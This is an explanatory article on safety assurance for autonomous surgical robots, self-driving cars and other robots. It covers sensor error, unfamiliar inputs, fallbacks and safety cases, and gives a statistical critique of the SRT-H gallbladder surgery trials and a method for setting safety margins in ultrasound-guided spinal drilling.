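# Safety assurance for autonomous surgery, self-driving cars and other robots when sensors are noisy or scenes are unfamiliar

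## What can go wrong between a sensor reading and a robot's action

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use before anyone relies on it, and that it remains so afterwards. Surgical robots, self-driving cars and robots that handle objects in homes or warehouses are harder to assure than older machines. They act on whatever readings their sensors produce, in places that no designer can describe in full, and much of their software consists of neural networks, which engineers fit to examples instead of writing line by line. A reading may be inaccurate, someone may have tampered with it, or it may accurately show something that appears nowhere in the examples. The robot still has to move or hold still within a fraction of a second.

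### From reading to movement

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a loop of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors turn the surroundings into data. Perception components turn the data into a description a program can use, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, walking left". Planning components predict what could happen next and select a course of action, which low-level controllers convert into braking force or motor torque. The loop then repeats with new sensor readings. Some robots instead have a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into movements, so engineers have no separate "understanding" to inspect.

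A sensor error can pass through every later stage without any of them malfunctioning. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers about 4 metres before braking starts and another 16 before it stops, so it must receive the brake command when a pedestrian is 20 metres away. If the distance sensor reads two metres too long, the command comes when the pedestrian is only 18 metres away. The car then hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h, even though the perception system recognised the pedestrian, the planner applied the right formula and the brakes delivered full force.

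A mistake in the understanding stage can lead to the wrong action even when the robot has measured distance accurately. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. If the network labels the pedestrian a vehicle, the car will slow a little when it should stop.

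Bone milling in surgery shows the same chain. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes the TSolution One, a robot for knee and hip operations. Its planning software fits the procedure to the patient's anatomy, and the robot then prepares the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. Before the cut, a step called registration aligns the plan with the actual bone. Suppose that a robot of this type starts with an alignment that is two millimetres off. Even if the plan is right and the arm follows it exactly, the cavity for the implant will be two millimetres from where it belongs. The robot's record will still show every cut in its proper place, because the robot measures its position against the same wrong alignment. A car takes fresh readings many times a second, so a single bad one can drop out of the estimate,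 but a robot that registers the bone only once carries the error through the whole cut, and the surgeon has to notice it.

### Four sources of error

The distance sensor and the misaligned bone are both cases of sensor noise, an error in the measurement itself. A common way to write a reading is z = x + b + ε, where x is the true value, b a constant offset (the bias) and ε random scatter. Averaging n independent readings shrinks the typical scatter by a factor of √n but does not change b. Averaging a hundred readings from the car's faulty sensor would give a very steady distance that is still two metres too long. Detecting a bias requires comparing the readings with something outside the sensor. The fault can also be in the software. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit.

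A degraded sensor still delivers data, but some information is lost. This can happen when a camera faces the sun, water drops sit on the lens, or smoke from a cutting instrument drifts in front of the endoscope, the camera inside the patient's body. Software can remove haze from an image or fill in damaged patches, and Ferreira and colleagues list many such methods. But the software estimates what is usually there, so its output is unreliable if the hidden object is unusual. A backup sensor is a better remedy, preferably one that still works in those conditions.

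An adversarial input is a scene or piece of data that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model err. Ferreira and colleagues cite attackers who paint black lines on a road so that a network reads them as a lane. The surgical equivalent would be tampering with images on their way from the scanner to the robot. Adversarial changes differ from random noise because an attacker can search for one that works, and the network then typically errs with high confidence. General-purpose checks are likely to miss these inputs too, so adversarial inputs need their own defences.

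A robot can fail in an unfamiliar scene even when all its sensors work. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network trained to label every pixel of a street scene using Cityscapes, a standard collection of urban images. The network cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road, because it has no label for dogs. Familiar objects can also cause errors when they look unfamiliar, such as a truck lying on its side, or a pedestrian in a winter coat when the detector was trained on summer images. In surgery, the problem might be scar tissue that has pulled an organ out of its usual place. Removing noise or adding a second camera does not help in these cases, because the image was already good.

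Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the data on which a model was trained, so the model's test results are no longer good evidence that its output is reliable. Hodge and colleagues classify these inputs using probability notation, with x as the input and y as the correct label. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a stop sign at night is still a stop sign, but its pixels differ from those in a daytime photograph. In a semantic shift, the labels themselves change because a new class appears or an old label acquires a new meaning. Usage varies, however, and Ferreira and colleagues count the winter coat and the overturned truck as semantic shift but keep a separate category, novelty, for things that fit no existing label.

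### What a confidence score leaves out

A road sign can be hard to identify because the image is blurred or because the network was not trained on that kind of sign. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise, blur or ambiguity in the measurement. They call the second epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge, in this case missing training data. The distinction affects what the robot should do next, because driving closer may resolve a blurred sign but will not help the network identify an unfamiliar one.

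Hodge and colleagues oversimplify slightly when they pair aleatoric uncertainty with covariate shift and epistemic uncertainty with semantic shift. If a network trained on daytime images fails at night, the cause is covariate shift, but collecting night-time images is part of the solution. The failure is therefore at least partly due to missing data, which is a source of epistemic uncertainty. It is more practical to ask whether a better measurement or more training examples would remove the uncertainty.

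Most classifiers report a confidence with each answer, and it is tempting to read this as a measure of both kinds of uncertainty. The usual formula, softmax, takes the raw score s of each class and computes

p(class k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

so that the results add up to one. Take a network with three classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give "car" a confidence of 99%. So do raw scores of −4, −9 and −10, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. Low scores all round might have been a hint that nothing on the list fits, and the division erases it. There is also no entry for "none of these". The dog must come out as a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist. Training, for its part, has taught the network to separate the classes where it had examples; far from those examples, nothing has fixed what the scores should be.

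Several methods are meant to recover the lost information. One group uses the denominator of the formula, which is about 407 for the high scores above and 0.02 for the low ones. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how far the answers disagree. This takes longer because every input needs several passes. Ferreira and colleagues judge that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, and that the faster approximations either still need too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

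A low plain confidence score is still a useful warning, although a high one is weak evidence that all is well. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five scores for spotting shifted images in which the plain score, the highest softmax probability, did best overall, though no score did best on every dataset and model.

### The world, the domain and the model

Engineers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), which states the place, weather, speed, task or type of patient for which they design a system. Hodge and colleagues show the consequences in a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is the world, meaning everything the system could meet. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned. M has holes, which the diagram labels B.

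The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A surgical counterpart would be a network that outlines the bone in scans of adult knees before a joint replacement. An ordinary stop sign in daylight and a typical arthritic knee both fall in the sound part of M, where test results are fairly reliable.

The designers excluded everything outside C. A Chinese traffic sign is outside C for a car designed for Europe, and a child's growing knee is outside C for a network meant for adults. No safety claim covers these cases. People can leave C without noticing, for example by importing a car designed for American roads into Britain.

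The part of C outside M contains the cases that designers undertook to handle but had too little data for. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare sign in only a few training images. An adult knee with a metal plate from an old fracture could be another example, if hardly any training scans showed such a plate.

The holes B are harder to find, because the model can fail there even when examples were available. Developers choose the settings that score best overall on the training data, and the resulting model may still fail to learn one particular sign. Similarly, a knee network that best matches surgeons' outlines on average could miss small bone spurs, because they hardly affect the average.

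A check on the stated conditions (is it snowing, is the patient an adult?) catches only departures from C. A detector that compares each input with the training data can also catch much of the thinly covered part of C. It may well pass an input from B, which can look like the training data in everything the detector measures. Hodge and colleagues still class B as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. Ferreira and colleagues speak of in-distribution errors, and argue that developers should judge a detector by whether it catches wrong predictions rather than unusual inputs. Their criterion is better for safety because a model can be wrong on familiar kinds of input. The best classifier they cite for ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, misclassified about 9% of test images, even though those images came from the same distribution as the training set.

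Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues mention a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should operate normally under a black ceiling, since the color has no bearing on the task, but networks often output high uncertainty in such cases. A detector that stopped the robot for every harmless novelty would make it useless, and in some places stopping would be dangerous.

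### Why a robot cannot simply abstain

A program that sorts photographs can pass a picture to a person instead of answering, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres for every second it waits for a person to decide. Checking for unfamiliar inputs also takes time. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on such checks report how long they take to run, and fewer still consider the worst case. Ferreira and colleagues observe that after an alarm, complex vision-based systems mostly hand control back to a human driver or brake hard. Handing over is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and hard braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

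One evening in 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, after what the police called a system malfunction. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The police reported no injuries.

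A system fault caused the Wuhan halt, but the San Francisco one in December 2025 began with an unfamiliar scene, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across the city. Cars of the American operator Waymo treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which works at a single junction, but Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, describes clusters of them standing motionless at intersections. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo, in *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, gives second-hand figures from an investigation by the magazine Fast Company: nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, about 60 cars that people had to remove by hand, and one ambulance that a robotaxi held up for 40 minutes. A plausible explanation is that stalled cars request help from remote operators, and too many did so at once that day. Stopping and calling a person is a reasonable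 plan for one car, but it works poorly when a whole fleet has the same problem in the same hour.

Stopping can also be dangerous in surgery. If a needle stops inside an organ that moves with the patient's breathing, the organ keeps moving and the tissue can tear. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a robot steering a catheter through blood vessels for a distant specialist should be able to pause when it detects a fault, and that hospitals train the staff in the room on how and when to step in. The training is as necessary as the pause, because a catheter that stops during stroke treatment leaves the clot in place.

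### Levels of autonomy, fallbacks, monitors and safety cases

How much of the task people have given a robot determines who has to act when the robot should not. For cars, the common scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and runs from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the human remains the driver, even if the car steers and controls its speed. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. A level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, so a driver who stops watching the road at level 1 is still the driver. At level 5, the operational design domain (ODD) has no limits, so C equals W in the diagram by Hodge and colleagues.

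Researchers in surgical robotics have borrowed the idea, and *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* gives the names in the table below. Lee and colleagues used a similar scale to classify 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They placed 42 at level 1 (under the surgeon's continuous control), four at level 2, three at level 3 and none above.

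| Level | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No autonomy |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Robot assistance |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Task-level autonomy |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Supervised autonomy |
| 4 | High driving automation | High-level autonomy |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Full autonomy |

Papers differ in how they number the autonomy levels of surgical robots. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling TSolution One at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts autonomous bone milling at level 4. Robots that only copy the surgeon's hand movements are at level 1 for Lee and colleagues and at level 0 in *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*. It is safer to ask who makes the plan, who carries it out and who can interrupt it than to rely on the level number.

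A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer continue safely, which may be to slow down, stop, withdraw or hand over to a person. For cars, SAE International (2016) defined it as the response, by the user or the system, that either continues the driving task or reaches a "minimal risk condition" after a relevant failure or when the car leaves the ODD. At level 3 the user is responsible for this response, and the car takes a measure such as stopping in its lane if the user does not react. At level 4 the system has to reach the minimal risk condition itself, and stopping the car is not always enough to do so, as Wuhan showed.

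A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the inputs, the model or its outputs can still be trusted. For a mobile factory robot, it may be enough to compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects. No comparably simple rule works on raw camera pixels, so Ferreira and colleagues look at monitors that examine a network's inputs, inner layers or outputs, or compare its results with another sensor's. One such monitor raises an alarm when an object flickers in and out of successive video frames. A monitor has to catch enough errors to reduce the danger without raising so many false alarms that the robot can't work. A safety filter intervenes more directly by changing a proposed movement just enough to keep the robot within set limits.

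The safety case connects these parts in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from the hazards of the whole system, sets out what each component must achieve to control them, and shows by test or analysis that each one does. A good test score is not enough. A detector that is right 99% of the time and processes ten images a second errs, on average, once every ten seconds. Some errors are harmless, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp, but missing a pedestrian could kill someone. The argument therefore has to cover which errors are dangerous and what will catch them. Hodge and colleagues add that the developers must maintain the case for as long as the system is in service, and that the system should log every violation of its requirements, since a violation in service can invalidate an argument that was sound when the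 system was approved.

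## Autonomous gallbladder surgery on pig organs

In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical reported that a robot had carried out a delicate part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the animal's body (ex vivo), none of which had appeared in its training data. The robot was controlled by SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), a learned policy that works from camera images. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, report a 100% success rate, with the robot "operating fully autonomously without human intervention". The result is impressive engineering but rather weak evidence of safety, because eight trials are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

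### Seventeen tasks and two networks

Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, according to the project website, *SRT-H* (2025). Before removing the organ, the surgeon has to clip and cut the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. SRT-H does only this step. In the Science Friday interview *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Johns Hopkins roboticist Axel Krieger described it as the second of the operation's three parts.

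*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the training data, lists 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts, and eight returns to a home position. One arm grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to expose the tubes. The other arm places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same on the right. After each clip or cut, this arm returns to the home position for a new clip or another tool.

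Two neural networks control the robot, a high-level policy and a low-level policy. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the high-level policy processes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds. It produces a task instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube", a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag that selects between them. The low-level policy combines the selected instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, and outputs roughly the next two seconds of movement.

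Because the networks are linked by ordinary language, a surgeon can read what the robot is about to attempt and correct it by voice. But an instruction such as "place second clip on left tube" specifies only the next task, not where on the tube the clip will land. It also identifies the tube by its position. Hansen and colleagues note that the left tube is typically the cystic duct, so the robot depends on people to position the organ with the cystic duct on the left.

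People also loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the scissors while the robot paused. "Without human intervention" therefore means nobody had to correct the robot or take over.

The high-level policy predicted the next task correctly 97% of the time, the correction flag 95% of the time, and the right correction, out of 18 possible ones, 70% of the time. If the flag were equally accurate during an operation, with a decision every three seconds, it would be wrong about once a minute. Most of these errors probably only delay the operation, since the policy decides again three seconds later.

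### Learning to recover

The training data came from 34 pig organs. Hansen and colleagues count about 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recovery demonstrations, totaling around 20 hours, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* puts the training set for SRT-H at roughly 16,000 sequences and 17 hours. Two research assistants without clinical backgrounds, trained by a surgical resident, operated the robot from its console, although press accounts describe a robot that learned from surgeons. One of the assistants recorded 31 of the 34 organs and about 94% of the demonstrations, so the policy largely imitates one person's technique.

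The assistants were able to collect over 500 demonstrations per organ because they used clips with a disabled latch and didn't fully close the scissors. They used a working clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition of each task. The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the most common surgical robot. It had a stereo endoscope and a camera on each of the two working instruments to improve depth perception.

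For the recovery demonstrations, the assistants deliberately started from a bad position, such as with the gripper beside the gallbladder instead of around it, and then corrected it. Krieger told Science Friday that predicting the robot's likely mistakes and adding them to the data by hand was probably the most complex part of the work.

The researchers argue that small failure rates compound over a long procedure because every task has to succeed. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 98% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 0.98^17 ≈ 71% of the time. If the robot also recovered from nine out of ten of its errors, the failure rate per task would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the sequence would succeed about 97% of the time. The researchers consider teaching recovery more promising than trying to eliminate every error, since no learned system is free of mistakes and no two organs are alike.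 A programmer would struggle to write a separate rule for every way soft tissue can slip out of a gripper.

ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure, or about 48 over the eight organs. Videos on the *SRT-H* website show the clip applier approaching both tubes at once and overshooting its target, and the gripper missing the gallbladder in another run. Each time, a corrective instruction brought the instrument back. Without these corrections, the score would very likely have been lower.

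To find out how much each part of the design contributed, the team ran four ablations, each removing one component: the corrective instructions, the wrist cameras, the division into two networks, or a round of fine-tuning in which the high-level policy learned from people's corrections while the robot was running. They report that the two-level design improves recovery. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of the results without wrist cameras. The robot placed the first clip in three of three attempts, and placed the third clip and cut the duct in two of three attempts each. Nine attempts are too few to measure what the cameras add, but the two failures show that the policy can fail on organs of this kind.

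The researchers acknowledge that the robot recovers from "small, non-critical mistakes". It can repeat a missed grasp, but it cannot undo a cut through the wrong tube. The policy also learned its corrections from errors that people had anticipated, and none of its three outputs is a request to stop and call the surgeon. The supervising surgeon has to notice when none of the learned corrections fits, unless engineers add a safety filter or a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

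The robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although its movements were shorter and smoother. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that someone could intervene. The comparison involved only one surgeon, and the robot and surgeon both used modified instruments that did not clip or cut, so that they could work on the same organs.

### How much eight successes prove

Suppose that every operation fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. One operation then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n operations in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect series, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a series would occur only 5% of the time:

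(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 8 this gives p ≈ 0.31. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still complete eight in a row about 5% of the time, and one that failed in 10% would do so 43% of the time. SRT-H may well be much more reliable than this, but eight organs are too few to show it.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of successes that a stricter claim requires:

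| Failure rate to be ruled out (95% confidence) | Successes needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 31.3% | 8 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a small failure rate p, the required number of operations is about 3/p. A single failure raises the number needed to show a rate below 1% from 299 to 473. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 7,000 failures a year if the robot performed every gallbladder removal in the United States.

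The 17 tasks on each organ are not independent trials. They share the same anatomy, lighting and camera position, and a poor grasp at the start can spoil every clip that follows. Applying the formula to all 136 successful tasks on the eight organs gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the failure rate per task, but that limit assumes independent trials. The eight returns to the home position are also much easier than the clips and cuts, so including them inflates the number of successes.

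Statisticians approximate the effect of such grouping by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With m = 17 and ρ = 0.2, the 136 tasks provide about as much information as 32 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they provide only as much as eight. Nobody can estimate ρ from these results, because no task failed and so there are no failures to check for clustering.

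Counting tasks separately would not lower the estimated risk to the patient. If the 17 tasks were independent and each had a 2.2% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.978^17, or 31% again.

Since 299 operations on real organs would be slow and expensive, some researchers hope to run most trials in simulation. Zbinden and colleagues trained a network to generate video of what the endoscope would show after each movement of the robot, then tested surgical policies inside that video. Across four suturing tasks on a practice pad, simulated and real success rates correlated well (r = 0.72), but the simulated rates were 14 percentage points too high on average. In the generated video, a needle sometimes snapped into a gripper that had missed it. The error grew to 32.5 points when the training videos contained no failed attempts. The gallbladder recordings contain no failed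 attempts either, only standard and recovery demonstrations. Such a simulator can help developers choose which policy to try next, but its error is far too large to establish a failure rate below 1%.

### Conditions missing from the laboratory

The formula also applies only to operations like those in the sample, and more trials would not remove this limitation. Even after 299 successes on organs in this laboratory, the 1% limit would apply only to organs in this laboratory.

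Hansen and colleagues describe conditions that differ from an operating room in many ways. For the recordings, a third robot arm held the tissue still and almost vertical, a custom rack supported it from below, and a clamp on the end of the duct kept bile from running out. People had already dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. In a patient, the liver and gallbladder move with every breath, so a clip applier has to follow its target or wait for it.

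The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. This was reasonable for a first dataset, but it matters for safety because the task labels assume normal anatomy. For example, "left tube" has no clear meaning where the two tubes cross. A policy trained on this dataset has no examples of such cases and no labels to describe them. Scarring and inflammation could cause similar trouble, since they can bind the tubes together or hide them. To use the robot within its operational design domain, a hospital would need someone to recognise unsuitable patients before switching it on.

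The pig organs also didn't bleed. The researchers coloured some tissue with red dye to imitate blood and, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025), changed the robot's starting position. The policy handled both changes. The dye test shows some tolerance of covariate shift, but real bleeding changes the correct action as well as the colours. Blood keeps flowing until someone stops it, and it can cover the tube that the robot is about to cut. An artery without blood pressure also can't leak, so a loose clip may look like a secure one.

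Smoke is less of a problem in this part of the operation because scissors produce none. It would become a problem if the robot went on to free the gallbladder from the liver with an electrically heated instrument.

Krieger said in The Robot Report that training SRT-H was like teaching a robot to "navigate any road, in any condition". Tests on eight preselected organs do not support so broad a claim. He was more cautious with Science Friday, saying the next step was live pigs, followed by a first study in humans and regulatory approval.

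### Results from living animals

In 2022, an earlier robot from Krieger's group, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), sutured sections of intestine together in live pigs. According to The Robot Report, STAR needed specially marked tissue, a highly controlled environment and a predetermined plan. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that STAR's special endoscope combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light that made the markers visible, and that engineers had written out by hand the states its program could enter. This makes STAR less flexible than SRT-H but easier to assure, since a reviewer can check a written plan and a finite list of states before the operation. STAR also operated on living tissue, which bleeds and moves, so SRT-H is not ahead in every respect.

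A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) has since tested a more general system in a live animal. CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) describes a robot that acts on visual input alone and lists three tasks it performed autonomously: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and clipping a blood vessel. The last resembles one of SRT-H's tasks. However, the CUHK robot performed its tasks separately, whereas SRT-H had to complete 17 in a sequence where an early mistake affects everything after it.

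In July 2026 two humanoid robots took part in gallbladder removals on live pigs, but they did not operate autonomously. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports two procedures in which a senior surgeon controlled the robot from a console, providing the perception and judgement that SRT-H has to provide itself. The study tested whether a general-purpose body can hold ordinary surgical instruments. The Brighter Side of News' *Surgical First* mentions control delays, overheating and repeated recalibration.

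The closest 2026 counterpart to SRT-H is a preprint from September. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments, recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits, and then had the policy operate on four others with two robot arms. The policy completed the operation in three, including the final cut with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, a controller stopped one arm at the handover because the arm was near its joint limits, and people finished the operation by hand. All four of these rabbits survived the week of observation.

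By the same reasoning, one failure in four attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 75%. If the fourth rabbit is excluded because the policy never got to act, three successes in three attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

The surgeon also identified the phase of the operation, which the high-level policy does in SRT-H. The rabbit policy needs to know the phase, and Yee and colleagues had built a network to infer it from the video. With the endoscope used on the live animals, the network's output matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon set the phase with a key. The same network had already failed on a dead rabbit, where it typically jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds. Unfamiliar images seem to have been enough to make it fail, even without bleeding or breathing. SRT-H uses a different network, and its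 97% accuracy may hold up better, but a test with a new endoscope would be an easy way to find out before operating on live animals.

Yee and colleagues added checks before the irreversible step. The heated instrument switched on only if the policy gave a strong enough activation signal twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it. SRT-H could use similar checks before each cut, with the surgeon confirming which tube lies between the blades.

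Their simulator experiments also show that choosing the policy with the smallest prediction error can mean choosing the least safe one. They retrained progressively more of the network that processes the images and measured how well each version predicted the surgeon's recorded movements. Across these versions, the average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port or the surroundings rose from 6% to 69%.

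Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue, because training first on dead rabbits made almost no difference once all 849 live demonstrations were available. It did reduce the prediction error when only a quarter of them were available. These results show that ex vivo training is unnecessary when there is enough live data. But Yee and colleagues never tested a policy trained only ex vivo in a living animal, so their results don't show how such a policy, like SRT-H, would perform there.

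## Ultrasound-guided spine surgery with uncertain measurements

SRT-H moves without estimating how far off its perception of the tissue might be. For a robot that drills into the spine, engineers can try to estimate this error and keep the drill at least that far from the nerves. Ao, Prajapat and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust-Sub-Gaussian Model Predictive Control for Safe Ultrasound-Image-Guided Robotic Spinal Surgery* for a drill that locates the bone by ultrasound. They prove that the drill stays within its limits with a chosen probability, provided that the measurement error satisfies a certain bound. So far they have tested the method only in simulation.

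### Finding a vertebra by ultrasound

To treat scoliosis, spinal injuries and unstable spines, surgeons drive screws through the pedicles, two narrow bridges of bone at the back of each vertebra. The spinal cord runs between the pedicles and nerve roots pass close by, so a screw hole that is off by a few millimetres can cause serious harm.

Most current spine robots track optical markers that the surgeon attaches to the bone. The camera needs a clear view of the markers, and attaching them can injure the patient further. Navigation systems also treat the spine as one rigid piece. According to *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement*, breathing and pressure from instruments shift the vertebrae after registration, which can lead to misplaced implants.

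Ultrasound could update the alignment several times a second. In the design by Ao and colleagues, one robot arm holds a 3D ultrasound probe and another holds the drill. A camera tracks both tools, so the only unknown is where the vertebra lies relative to the probe. A neural network marks the bone surface in the ultrasound images. A program then shifts and rotates the bone model from the patient's CT scan until it overlaps as much as possible with the marked surface. The result is five numbers, three for the position of the drill tip and two for the drill's direction, all relative to the hole the surgeon planned.

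The network marks the bone surface only roughly. On 200 synthetic test images, the marked and true surfaces overlapped in 52% of the area they covered together. This figure may understate the network's accuracy, because a thin line loses most of its overlap if it shifts by a pixel or two.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (Ao, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) explains why the distribution of the error in the five numbers is harder to describe. The network and the alignment program turn pixels into a position by a nonlinear calculation, so even if the pixel noise is the same everywhere, it can produce a small error at one drill position and a large, lopsided one at another. The usual assumption that the error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve, also called Gaussian) therefore fails, and so does the weaker assumption that the distribution stays the same as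 the drill advances.

### A bound that needs no known distribution

Ao and colleagues also split a reading into true value, bias and random scatter, z = x + m + ε, but they let the bias m change with the drill's position. Nobody has to know it, as long as it never exceeds a limit b in either direction. The scatter averages zero and has to be sub-Gaussian, which means that for some number s

E[exp(λε)] ≤ exp(s²λ²/2) for every real number λ.

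E is the average over all possible errors. The exponential gives large errors much more weight in that average, so the inequality limits how often they can occur. Roughly, extreme errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Normal errors satisfy the condition, and so does any zero-mean error with a fixed maximum size. The distribution may change from one reading to the next if the same s covers all of them.

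A safety margin follows in a few lines. For any positive λ, the probability that ε reaches some value t is at most E[exp(λε)]/exp(λt), and hence at most exp(s²λ²/2 − λt). The choice λ = t/s² makes this as small as possible and leaves exp(−t²/(2s²)). Setting that equal to a permitted failure probability d, solving for t and adding the bias limit gives

margin = b + s·√(2 ln(1/d)).

For a single measurement with b = 0.5 mm, s = 0.4 mm and d = 0.001, the square root is 3.72, so the margin is 0.5 + 1.49, or about 2.0 mm. Making the permitted failure probability d a thousand times smaller, 0.000001, increases the margin by only 0.6 mm, to about 2.6 mm, because d appears inside a logarithm.

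The next table shows how the margin for d = 0.001 depends on what engineers know about the scatter, with the same 0.5 mm of bias and a standard deviation of 0.4 mm.

| Knowledge about the scatter | Multiple of 0.4 mm | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3.09 | 1.7 mm |
| Sub-Gaussian with s = 0.4 mm | 3.72 | 2.0 mm |
| Standard deviation only | 31.6 | 13.1 mm |

Dropping the assumption that measurement errors follow a bell curve widens the margin by 0.3 mm in this example. If we assume only their standard deviation, the margin becomes wider than the bone.

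Averaging repeated readings reduces the part of the margin that covers scatter, but not the part that covers bias. A hundred independent readings would cut the margin for d = 0.001 to 0.65 mm, but neither more readings nor a higher accepted risk could bring it below 0.5 mm.

A 4 mm drill, the size in the simulation, has 2.5 mm of bone on each side if it runs exactly down the middle of a pedicle 9 mm wide. A margin of 2.0 mm therefore leaves the planner 0.5 mm of freedom, and a margin of 2.6 mm leaves none unless the surgeon accepts that the drill may break slightly through the side. Real systems may also have larger errors than the example. *Feasibility of Augmented Reality-Guided Robotic Ultrasound with Cone-Beam CT Integration* (2026) describes a robotic ultrasound system for spine procedures and reports an error of 1.72 ± 0.62 mm in matching ultrasound to the CT scanner, measured on a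 model of the body. That figure is a three-dimensional distance that mixes bias with scatter, so it cannot be used directly in the formula, but it makes a bias limit of 0.5 mm look optimistic.

### Planning inside a smaller region

The drill's controller uses model predictive control. It predicts where the drill will go over the next several steps and searches for the sequence of movements that brings it to the target while minimizing an objective function. It executes only the first movement, then takes a new measurement and plans again. Errors in the later steps of a plan do little harm because the controller replaces the plan before reaching them.

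Ao and colleagues define the allowed region as a funnel, wide outside the body and narrow inside the bone. The region allows the drill to break through the side of the pedicle by less than 2 mm, and a depth limit keeps it from coming out at the far end. The controller shrinks this region by the margin on every side and plans inside what remains. If the planned position is in the smaller region, the true position is in the full one with at least the chosen probability.

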